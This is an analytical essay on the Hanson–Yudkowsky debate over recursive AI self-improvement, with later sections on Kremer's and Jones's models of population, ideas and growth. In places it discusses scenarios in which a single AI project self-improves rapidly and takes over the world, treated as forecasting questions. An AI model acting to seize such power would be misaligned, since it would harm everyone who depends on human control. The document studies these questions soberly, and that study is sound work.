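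The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every doubling takes the same 18 months of the engineers' time. Yudkowsky noted that we can't tell from the historical record whether progress in chips depends on calendar time or on thinking time, because human brains have always run at the same speed. He sensibly preferred thinking time, because progress comes from research rather than from the passage of time. But the record fits other possibilities too. Another commenter asked how much of Moore's law was due to the growing number of people working on it, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that sustaining the law has taken more and more labour.

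If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the engineers need 18 months of work, then 36, then 72. But they also think twice as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes 18 calendar months and the runaway growth disappears. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work, the calendar times are 18 months, 13.5, 10.1 and so on. Chip speed then still becomes infinite, but after 72 months instead of 36. Running the engineers on their own chips is a very strong form of feedback, but its outcome still depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

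### Three definitions

In reply to the post, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky could mean either of two things by "recursive". The first is a loop of several growth factors, each helping the next, which may or may not make growth accelerate. The second is accelerating growth itself, and it would then be an open question whether any particular situation, such as sped-up people researching how to speed up, was recursive.

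Yudkowsky rejected both. He said that adding a recursion means replacing a function that describes progress over time, y = F(t), with dy/dt = F(y), so that the rate of progress depends on what the process has produced so far instead of on time. He had used this substitution to turn linear earnings into compound interest, and Moore's law into a curve that reaches infinity.

The table applies each definition to the examples. "Accelerating" here means that the percentage growth rate rises.

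| Example | Do factors form a loop? | Does growth accelerate? | Does output replace the calendar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, interest spent | No | No | No |
| Bond, 80% of interest reinvested | Yes | No, it stays at 4% | Yes |
| Compiler that optimizes itself | Yes | No, it stops at 25% | Arguably |
| Engineers with computers on their desks | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers who run on their own chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

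If any feedback loop counts as recursion, almost everything is recursive. The compiler and the uploaded engineers both count, although the compiler gains 25% and the engineers' improvement goes to infinity. Under this definition, Hanson is plainly right that economies are recursive, but we learn nothing about how fast an AI would improve.

Defining recursion as acceleration has the opposite fault, because it excludes compound interest, Yudkowsky's own illustration. It would also include an industry that sped up only because a government kept raising its budget. And it would make "recursion leads to accelerating growth" true by definition, although Hanson doubted that claim.

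Yudkowsky's definition, which replaces F(t) with F(y), is the most precise of the three, but he had trouble applying it. In the post, he compared the compiler to a single bond and said it was not a sustained recursion. In the comments, he treated the compiler as a function folded in on itself but with flat or bounded output, which is why the table has "arguably".

Hanson described the replacement as adding one more power to the growth equation. Yudkowsky was unsure what he meant and suspected a misunderstanding, but the description is exactly right for the chip engineers. The replacement multiplies the speed of improvement by A, so r goes up by 1. Growth then reaches infinity only if r ends up above 1, so r must have been above 0 before the replacement, which means progress was already faster than linear. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the roboticist Hans Moravec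 found the same threshold. Putting the researchers on the chips is enough for a singularity if chip speed would otherwise have grown as the square of time, but not if it would have grown linearly.

Replacing human engineers with uploads can even slow growth. Suppose the first uploads think at a tenth of human speed. Their first doubling of chip speed takes 180 calendar months. In that time, human engineers would have doubled it ten times, making chips 1,024 times as fast. If the uploads' progress continues, they eventually overtake the human engineers. But if chips reach a physical limit while the uploads are still slower than people, the replacement only delays reaching that limit.

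The new version can overtake the original even when returns are "sublinear", although Yudkowsky told Hanson that it would be slower in that case. For example, if F(t) is the square root of t and y starts barely above zero, the new curve is roughly t²/4, which is below the original until t is about 2.5 and above it afterward.

Hanson next objected to Yudkowsky's description of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's work as "not recursive enough". A function either replaces the calendar or it doesn't, so recursion in that sense can't come in degrees. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had not sped up his own engineering enough to produce further inventions that would speed it up again. This is a good answer, but it returns to the idea of a loop and adds a requirement about the loop's strength. Hanson noticed this and remarked that he saw no differential equations in what Yudkowsky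 had said about Intel.

### Giving Intel the wrong computers

Yudkowsky's comments about Intel offered a way to test how strong a feedback loop is, by changing one factor from outside and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. For the saver, the outside change is a $10,000 windfall. Someone who buys a fixed $100 bond every year will have the same income afterwards as they would have had without it. Someone who invests half of any money they find will put $5,000 into bonds and, at 5%, earn another $250 a year, which can buy more bonds.

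Yudkowsky imagined two changes to the chip industry. In the first, Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, ten years out of date. In the second, they received computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn how they worked. He guessed that the doubling time of 18 months would change only slightly, to perhaps 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. He then imagined giving the uploaded engineers chips from six doublings in the future, with no new knowledge. They would work 64 times as fast, and progress would be 64 times as fast too.

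Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections. One came from a commenter named Jed, who had spent two years in Intel's manufacturing process development. Jed said that more computing power did lead to faster progress, that the relation was probably close to linear, and that the effect was "not small". The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and engineers find and fix these paths by simulating the chip's physics. Better simulations let them get closer to the limit, but a lack of computing power usually held the simulations back. Buying more old processors would not make up for their lower speed, because software that runs well on many processors at once was hard to write and harder to change.

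Yudkowsky had allowed that physics simulations might be an exception to his guess. He said he hadn't known Intel depended on them so heavily, and asked Jed for a rough estimate. Jed thought that with computers from ten years ahead, design cycles might run hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and improving that takes physical experiments, many of which a faster computer would not speed up. Jed conservatively assumed that process development would not change at all. Redesigning much the same chip hundreds of times as often would then make little economic sense, and Intel would probably have tried more radical designs instead.

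If progress means the speed of designing a chip, the loop was strong and Yudkowsky's guess was far too low, but he may have been roughly right if it means the number of transistors per chip. If each generation needed both design and process development, one after the other, the slower of the two would limit the gain. For example, if each took nine months, even instant design would only cut the cycle from 18 months to nine.

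The two halves of Yudkowsky's test can also give different answers. Jed thought that with hundreds of times less computing power, Intel would have had to be extremely conservative and release new designs much more slowly. But an input can be essential without being what limits progress, so that removing it does great damage even though adding more helps little. A single number for the strength of the loop would hide this difference.

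Tyler raised another problem, which is that an experiment on one company would miss indirect effects. He agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on Intel's own productivity, but said they also helped people all over the world write software and design monitors and keyboards, which Intel then used. To test the whole loop, economists would have to give everybody the faster computers and wait for the benefits to reach Intel. Nobody can run that experiment, so they have to estimate such effects from history, where many things change at once.

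### How large is "tremendous"?

Yudkowsky eventually described recursion as a matter of degree. He now asked whether changing Intel's computers would "tremendously slow or accelerate" the company's progress or have "only small fractional effects". Hanson replied that he didn't know what distinguished the two cases. He thought Yudkowsky could perhaps define the distinction in a very simple model, but didn't see how to extend that definition to more realistic ones.

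Part of the complaint can be answered by measuring the strength of the feedback, which doesn't require deciding what counts as "tremendous." Economists do this with elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. The elasticity is 1 for the uploaded engineers, because doubling chip speed doubles their rate of progress. Yudkowsky's guess about the real Intel implies an elasticity of about 0.01. He expected ten years of Moore's law, which makes computers roughly a hundred times as fast, to speed up progress by about 6%, or less than 1% per doubling. Jed's "close to linear" implies a figure near 1, at least for design, which is roughly a hundred times Yudkowsky's.

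But we still can't tell from the elasticity of one factor whether growth will accelerate. If Jed's figure had applied to the whole industry and nothing had offset it, a hundredfold increase in computing power would have cut the doubling time from 18 months to less than a week. No such drop happened, because the work was getting harder almost as fast as the strong feedback loop was speeding it up. According to Jed, chips had become hundreds of times more complex while design cycles stayed about the same length, so the added complexity used up the extra computing power.

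So Hanson was right that no fixed size of effect separates recursion from ordinary growth. The important question is whether r is above 1 after counting all the feedback and everything that makes progress harder.

Settling the dispute therefore requires the loosest of the three definitions, the loop, and a measurement of the loop's strength. Replacing F(t) with F(y) helps work out what would happen if an AI took over all of its own research. But it assumes that research has the same returns when faster or different minds do it, and those returns were a large part of Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement. Yudkowsky himself moved toward this approach in 2013, when he turned to returns on cognitive reinvestment. A protected level, which Yudkowsky thought the brain was for human science, may be a reason to expect a weaker loop, but it doesn't determine how weak the loop is.

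## Hanson's objection that economies are already recursive

Hanson doubted that it would be new for an AI to improve whatever improves it, though he did not deny that this might happen. When Yudkowsky published a long account of recursive self-improvement in December 2008, Hanson replied in a comment that growth through one "growth channel" (one of the ways an economy or other system grows) had opened up further channels before. For him, the question was how similar those earlier cases were to an AI that gets smarter and can then change its own design in more and better ways.

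Hanson never set out the objection step by step, but the posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint supply three premises:

1. Growth through one channel has often opened up others, and economists already have tested models of how this works.
2. Such loops have usually added up to steady exponential growth. The growth rate itself has jumped only about three times, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry.
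3. Nobody has shown that an AI redesigning itself differs enough from the earlier loops to justify expecting something else.

He concluded that a single AI was very unlikely to grow, suddenly and mostly by its own efforts, until it could take over the world.

### Four loops and three jumps

Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate gives four of Hanson's cases. A larger population contains more people who might invent something, and some inventions let the same land feed more people. Cheaper transport brings each producer more customers, which makes specialising worthwhile, and some specialists find ways to make transport cheaper still. People can use tougher equipment in more places, such as deeper mines, and get the materials for more equipment. Cheaper information storage lets a firm record more of its work and find more ways to improve it.

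Economists had studied such loops well before the debate. In theories of endogenous growth, technology improves because of what people in the model do, rather than at a rate the economist chooses in advance. According to Open Philanthropy, Michael Kremer applied this idea in 1993 to population figures going back a million years.

Yudkowsky could accept all four cases because human brains do the inventing in each, which leaves what he calls the protected level unchanged. The cases show that feedback is common, but not how strong it is or whether feedback that changes the inventor would be stronger.

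The second premise is less reassuring than it sounds. Hanson thought that another jump might well come within a century, and that the world economy might then double every week to month. He also saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the old pattern would not continue. Yudkowsky remarked that most economists would probably dismiss Hanson's model of growth with machine intelligence as readily as they would dismiss Yudkowsky's. Hanson took extremely fast growth seriously, and mainly objected to the idea that one AI project would produce it alone.

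On the third premise, Hanson pointed out that the ability to change one's own design is different from the wisdom to change it well. EURISKO, for example, could modify itself but soon ran short of that wisdom. But the premise is mostly about the burden of proof. Hanson thought anyone who predicted a break with the past should have to show why. Yudkowsky thought he had done so by pointing to a feedback loop that past growth did not contain.

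### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson had opened the exchange in November with an imaginary company called UberTool. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Aid can run in a circle, with A aiding B, B aiding C, C aiding D and D aiding A. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools may improve together very quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought that such storms usually run out soon, and that no more than three had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

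Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering UberTool, a company that believes it has found the tools for another storm of mutual improvement. UberTool will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to enter other industries only when its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. Hanson asked what would convince readers that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

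The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. He then led a team that built many of the tools he had described. In 1968, they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought the conditions for UberTool's plan could hardly have been better. The computer was the most powerful invention of the century, computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, and Engelbart knew in detail what they would look like. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools do not seem to have made them radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that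 seeing modern software in advance would have helped much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the comparison was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took it more seriously after reading the opening of Engelbart's proposal, and answered with arithmetic. Suppose Engelbart expects better editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but has overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is fighting the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%, because a word processor does not help anyone think of good sentences or arguments. Inventing better computers also depends mostly on thinking that the computer does not help with.

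The second calculation concerns the share of its progress that a company produces itself. Engelbart's team needed chips, electricity and ideas from outside. If a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. In terms of the self-optimizing compiler, k would be about 0.01, and all later rounds of improvement together would add only about 1% to the first gain.

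The figures are illustrations, and Yudkowsky admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. Hanson also found it hard to believe that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky's answer was sound. Most office work does not produce better computers, so office workers can become much more productive even if the loop is very weak.

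But the arithmetic also brings Yudkowsky's position closer to Hanson's. It implies that a loop's strength depends on how much of the whole process is inside it, and brains are only one part of that process. Yudkowsky wrote that explosive growth requires bringing as many as possible of the processes that drive it into the loop. As with process development at Intel, any part of the research that an AI could not speed up would limit the gain.

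### The test against history

In June 2008, Hanson tried to check Yudkowsky's account against history. He read it as ranking innovations by how deeply they change the process of improvement. On this reading, the largest jumps in growth should have come with new kinds of optimizer, such as natural selection or human culture. Cells, sex, writing and science, which changed existing optimizers, should have brought smaller jumps, and ordinary inventions should have mattered least.

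The fossil record gave this ranking little support. Hanson listed five dramatic events: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5 billion), single cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction among such cells (1.1 billion) and animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five changed how evolution works, and none introduced a new kind of optimizer. He acknowledged that the record is poor, and put more weight on humans, farming and industry. He estimated that these three raised the growth rate by similar amounts, but the ranking implied that the first increase should have been much larger than the other two.

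The causes did not seem to fit either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but Hanson thought it far more plausible that farming led to writing. Few people could write, and their writing did little to help grow crops. He thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live off one place instead of wandering. As for industry, scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places without achieving much. Hanson guessed that the crucial change was the formation of networks of specialists, which required an economy already large and dense enough to support them.

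Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into him, and that farming hadn't crossed his mind when he listed the major innovations. In his own account, evolution gave humans language and the ability to plan, and they worked out that sowing seeds would bring food months later. Some areas came to support a hundred times as many people, who were worse fed and perhaps thought slightly worse. He agreed with Hanson that farming came before writing, which he placed at the end of the cascade that farming set off. On this account, farming helped the search for new ideas mainly by supplying more brains.

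Hanson then asked why we should worry that a change to the improving process would cause a speed-up in the future if such changes had not caused the speed-ups of the past.

Yudkowsky answered in November that economic output and population are poor measures of optimization. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy will replace the old kind. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, land that fed 100 wolves will then feed about 91, so the population falls even though evolution has found a better design. Similarly, if every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 30%, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers, leaving none for investors. Yudkowsky would rather have measured how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change.

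The wolf example does show that a process can improve without the improvement appearing in its output. But Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether an AI could take over the world, which would require it to produce something. If its methods improved enormously but its output stayed the same, few people would worry about it. The reply also creates a problem for Yudkowsky, because if we can't judge a process by the growth it produces, past growth can't support his view any more than it can refute it. Hanson's test was weak too, since it used a handful of events whose causes, as he said, scholars have long disputed.

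### Tested concepts and unopened boxes

The disagreement about history led to one about method. Hanson's rule was "test near, apply far". He argued that new theories are very easy to invent, so people should first test them on subjects they know well. For example, someone who thinks they can explain how Einstein made his discoveries should check whether the explanation also works for ordinary insights, which are much more common.

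Hanson thought growth economics met this standard. In its terms, Yudkowsky was describing a mostly self-contained system whose ability depends mainly on knowledge, and whose growth suddenly speeds up because a feedback channel has widened. Many researchers had spent decades modeling such systems and comparing the models with data. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was asking people to rely on concepts he had worked out himself and hardly anyone else had used.

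Yudkowsky objected that these models treat the human brain as a black box. All their data come from economies in which human brains did the research, so a model can fit every observation and still leave out what happens when the brains change. He gave the example of Hanson's model of growth with machine intelligence, in which, as he read it, machine workers become cheaper but never faster or smarter.

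Hanson replied that simple growth models use a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky thought that this hid the most important difference, between having more workers and having faster ones. He argued that a hundred times as many researchers will not do in one year what the original group would do in a hundred. Someone whose chips became a hundred times as fast could run more AI researchers, or run the same ones faster, and would choose whichever worked better. The gain would therefore be at least as large as from speeding up the existing researchers a hundredfold. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed separately, so the two nearly agreed on this point.

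Yudkowsky also complained that data often test only a small part of a theory. Some growth models assume that people find new ideas by combining old ones. With 100 ideas there are 161,700 possible combinations of three, and with 200 there are more than 1.3 million. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains the economist Martin Weitzman's version, in which possible ideas eventually become so numerous that growth depends on the resources available for exploring them. Yudkowsky pointed out that any theory with more ideas than explorers would fit the same history. The differences between these theories hardly matter as long as explorers are scarce. If AI made explorers plentiful, the supply of good ideas could become the limit, and growth would then depend on the untested part of the theory.

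Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only concepts that had proved useful before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. His rule can therefore fail for the largest changes, which is a serious weakness if advanced AI is one of them. But this does not make any particular untested theory likely to be right, and Hanson had good reason to want more than a plausible story before accepting a forecast as extreme as Yudkowsky's. The rule seems more useful for limiting confidence in new ideas than for ruling them out.

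### Who keeps the gains

For one AI to take over suddenly, growth has to become very fast and one project has to keep most of the benefit. Either can happen without the other. Computing power, for example, has grown quickly for decades, but no country or company has kept the gains to itself.

Near the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning the second of these. He had earlier listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leaks of information, shared standards and reliance on other firms' products keep competitors close together. The gap grows when early wins make later ones easier, or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. The first form of life seems to have left no trace of any rival, but farming and industry produced much less extreme winners, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking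 more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed that leaks of knowledge matter. In 2013 he argued that even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the leading country does not pull further and further ahead, because its improvements soon spread to others. He expected much less of this among AIs, because their designs in 2008 were so different that they could hardly exchange anything they had learned. He thought that even two copies of the same program that had each formed a concept of an apple would effectively be thinking in different languages.

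Hanson expected the variety in AI designs to disappear. New technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on a few standards, as cars did after the steam-powered models. He imagined a community of AI developers who use common designs and improve their systems mainly by accumulating shared content. The whole industry might grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. To break away, a project would need a long series of powerful insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and Hanson considered even that nowhere near enough to take over the world.

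The two questions are separate, but the answer to one affects the other. Suppose a rival copies everything the leader does, one year late. If the leader's abilities double every 20 years, the rival is always about 3.5% behind. If they double every month, the leader is 4,096 times as capable, though a rival who could copy everything within a day would be only about 2% behind. The size of the lead therefore depends on how long copying takes relative to the doubling time. In a more extreme example from Yudkowsky, emulated human researchers think ten thousand times as fast as people do, so a 50-minute lead would give them almost a year of extra work.

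Sharing improvements among AIs would not necessarily help people either. Yudkowsky noted that it is much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with one another than that humans would keep pace with them, since nobody can install an AI's improvements in a human brain. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by attacking humans. This argument is about law and cooperation, and growth theory does little to support it. Hanson has continued to take the reassuring side. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists an August 2023 interview titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers".

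### Who predicted better

About 15 years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with what had happened. The review covers only predictions for which there was strong evidence by then, and favours the one whose believers would have been less surprised by the outcome. The table gives five of its verdicts.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
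|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or emulated human brains come first? | AI | Probably emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
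| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Content and computing power | Hanson |

The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though it allows for anything from a rough tie to a clear win. Most AI research had settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. People could even average the internal numbers of two versions of an image generator and get a sensible blend, which would be surprising if their concepts were in different languages. Progress had also depended on enormous increases in computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996.

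Two of Hanson's three successes are about whether gains spread, the part of the dispute he cared about most. They show that developers can copy one another's methods, but not that they will always be allowed to. A company can use the standard design and keep its improvements secret. The finding about computing power also bears on speed, because an AI that needs far more chips has to obtain them. But the review did not test what happens to growth once AI does most of its own research.

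The review also endorses Hanson's preference for concepts that have already made successful predictions. But relying on established opinion gave him mixed results. He expected emulations first partly because he accepted most veteran AI researchers' view that programming an AI directly would take many decades. He backed Cyc because he found Lenat's explanation of EURISKO's failure plausible. It was reasonable to trust these authorities in 2008, but Yudkowsky did better on both questions by relying on his own ideas about how intelligence works.

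## Population and the supply of ideas

The first of Hanson's ordinary feedback loops runs from people to inventions and back to more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled both halves of this loop and compared the result with estimates of world population going back a million years. He found that for most of history the population growth rate itself seems to have kept rising, which counts against Hanson's premise that such loops usually add up to steady exponential growth.

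### From people to ideas and back again

Kremer first assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas. Since ideas are nonrival, a better plough can raise harvests by the same percentage whether ten thousand farmers use it or ten million. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. If P is population and g is how inventive each person is,

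growth rate of A = gP

Here the population P includes everyone who can learn from one another, so over long periods it usually means the whole world. A small country can be rich without inventing much. Kremer's example was Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but had the skills and institutions to use others' inventions.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth uses up any gain in living standards. The amount of land is fixed, so each additional farmer adds less food than the one before. If land's share of output is one third, a figure Kremer used in his examples, income per person is proportional to A/P^(1/3). If technology doubles, income per person doubles at first, but then more children survive and the population grows until income is back where it started. By then P^(1/3) has doubled too, so there are eight times as many people.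 A 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Combining the two assumptions gives

growth rate of P = 3 × growth rate of A = 3gP

So a population of 200 million should grow at twice the percentage rate of a population of 100 million. Multiplying both sides by P gives dP/dt = 3gP². This is the growth equation with r = 2, the same case as the engineers who run on their own chips. This growth requires both halves of the loop. If the population stayed constant, technology would grow exponentially, and if technology grew at a fixed rate for some outside reason, population would also grow exponentially.

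### A million years of population figures

To test this, Kremer plotted the growth rate of world population against its size over 37 intervals, starting in 1,000,000 BC. A straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and the line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts. The table compares some of his figures with the growth rates from the fitted line.

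| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth per year on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | about 0 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

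If population had followed the line from 1960 onwards, it would have become infinite in about 2023. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had done a similar calculation in 1960 without an economic model. They announced, in what Kremer presumed was a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The figures are much less reliable than the table suggests. Most of those for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that the atlas's estimates for years before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. The atlas gives populations for Burma back to 400 BC, but the sources it cites are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. It also gives Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year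 before 1900.

Guinnane also found circular reasoning in McEvedy and Jones, who defended a low world total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Kremer had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that filling gaps with exponential curves, whose percentage growth rate is constant, should make his pattern harder to find. That is a fair reply about gaps, but adjusting the early figures to get a smooth rise may also remove long periods of stagnation that would count against his model. The demographer John Durand, for example, estimated about 300 million people in AD 1 and 310 million a thousand years later. On Kremer's line, a population of 300 million should have grown by about 0.16% a year, enough to multiply it nearly fivefold in that time even at a constant rate.

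Kremer got similar results from other estimates, including a series that puts the population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million instead of 7 million. The slope of the line hardly changes because the early figures have very little influence on the fit. Growth was so slow then that even enormous errors in population barely move the points on the graph, and the last few centuries largely determine the line. The similar results are therefore less reassuring than they seem. The fitted equation also describes the whole period poorly, since starting from the 170 million people of AD 1, it gives an infinite population in the twelfth century.

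Population growth very probably sped up long before the industrial revolution. In Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. If there were 10 million people in 10,000 BC, as some scholars think, rather than 4 million, the middle figure would still be about 0.028%. But the evidence doesn't establish that growth sped up in proportion to population.

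Even perfect data would not settle whether larger populations caused the faster growth. Each invention might have made the next easier, regardless of how many people were looking. Kremer calculated that for this effect to match his line, a doubling of technology would have to make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but growth rates did not rise eightfold.

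This is a good argument against one rival explanation, but a series of separate causes could also fit. Hanson would describe the same history as long stretches of exponential growth, with jumps when farming and industry arrived. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full series, but he found one when he left out the years after 1960. He preferred the smooth version because it follows from a simple theory. With so few reliable data points, it is difficult to say more.

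### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other evidence comes from a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Contact nearly ended among the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, tiny Flinders Island and the combined landmass of Eurasia and Africa. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors, so they should have had better technology and more people per square kilometre by the time Columbus restored contact.

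Kremer used the population density of Eurasia and Africa in 1500 to set the strength of the feedback loop between population and ideas, and then calculated what the densities of the other regions should have been.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | used to set the model |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
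| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | none given |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order as their land areas. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even some Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the five regions would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order.

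Those odds overstate the evidence a little, because a large landmass has advantages besides more inventors. It is likely to have more kinds of plants and animals worth domesticating and a wider range of climates. Land quality also matters, and more than half of Australia is desert. Five regions are too few to separate these effects.

The model correctly predicted that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change in 11,500 years. But its prediction for the Americas was less than a sixth of the actual density, and it required a loop about six times as strong as the one Kremer had found in the world figures. The comparison is better evidence than the graph that population affects technology, because an outside event separated the regions, but it is little help in estimating how strong the effect is.

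The simple model also leaves out the loss of ideas. Tasmania's people once made bone tools but later lost the ability, which suggests that a small population may forget ideas as well as find fewer of them. If so, a loop that accelerates in a large population could run backwards in a small one. Kremer thought this possibility mattered little for the world as a whole.

### Ideas that get harder to find

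Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 shares the first half of Kremer's simple loop. In Romer's model, knowledge grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people looking for ideas. A constant number of researchers produces exponential growth forever, and a growing number makes growth speed up. Charles Jones objected that this did not fit the decades after the war, when population rose but productivity growth stayed flat or fell. He proposed a more general version, which he published in 1995. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, compares the two approaches using what economists call an idea production function:

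dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive they are. The exponent λ reflects how researchers affect one another's work. If they often duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and if they learn enough from one another, it could be above 1. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Romer's model sets λ to 1 and β to 0. Jones argued that β is above 0, a view known as semi-endogenous growth.

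Dividing by A shows that technology grows at the rate δL^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if L^λ and A^β rise equally fast. If the number of researchers grows by n a year, L^λ grows by λn, while A^β grows by β times the growth rate of A. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = λn/β

Jones uses λ = 1 and β = 3, based on measurements of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year. After about 69 years, there are eight times as many researchers and technology has doubled. Each 1% gain in technology then takes 2³ = 8 times as much research as it did at the start, so the larger workforce is just enough to keep growth at 1% a year.

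The formula for long-run growth does not include δ, the productivity of researchers. If all researchers suddenly became twice as productive, growth would jump from 1% to 2%. But as technology advanced faster, new ideas would become harder to find more quickly, and growth would drift back to 1%. Technology would remain about 26% above its old path. To raise the growth rate permanently, researchers would have to keep becoming more productive.

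If the number of researchers stops growing, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^(1−β), so r is 1 − β. With β = 3, r is −2, and growth slows. Technology that starts out growing by 1% a year takes 233 years to double and another 1,867 years to double again.

How could population growth have accelerated for so long if returns to knowledge diminish this quickly? In Kremer's loop, better technology also leads to more inventors. Substituting the idea production function into his model gives an exponent for population of

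r = 1 + λ − β × land's share of output

With λ = 1 and β = 0, r is 2, as in the simple version. With β = 3 and a land share of one third, r is 1, so population would have grown exponentially at a constant rate. But Kremer also considered an economy that uses capital as well as labour and in which land's share is only a tenth. There, r would be 1.7 even with β = 3. The same rate of diminishing returns can therefore produce either steady or accelerating growth, depending on how strongly land limits population.

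Kremer looked for values of λ and β that fitted both the long acceleration and a modern economy with technology growing by 2% a year and population by 1%. With a land share of one third, he got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. His β is a fifth of Jones's. Perhaps the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster now than it did in the past, or perhaps the two methods measure different things. Measurements from modern laboratories and companies may not apply well to the first farmers.

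### The link from income to births

All of this depends on better technology leading to more people. For most of history it did, because extra food kept more children alive. In much of the modern world it no longer does, because of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones.

In Kremer's fuller model, the loop itself causes this. The simple version assumes that population adjusts at once to whatever technology can support. But people can have only so many children, and those children take many years to grow up and have children and ideas of their own. Eventually technology improves too quickly for population to keep up. Suppose technology grows by 1% a year. With a land share of one third, that could support population growth of 3%. If population grows by only 2%, income per person rises by about a third of a percent a year. Population growth still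 speeds up as long as higher income leads to more births, but beyond some level of income, people start to have fewer children.

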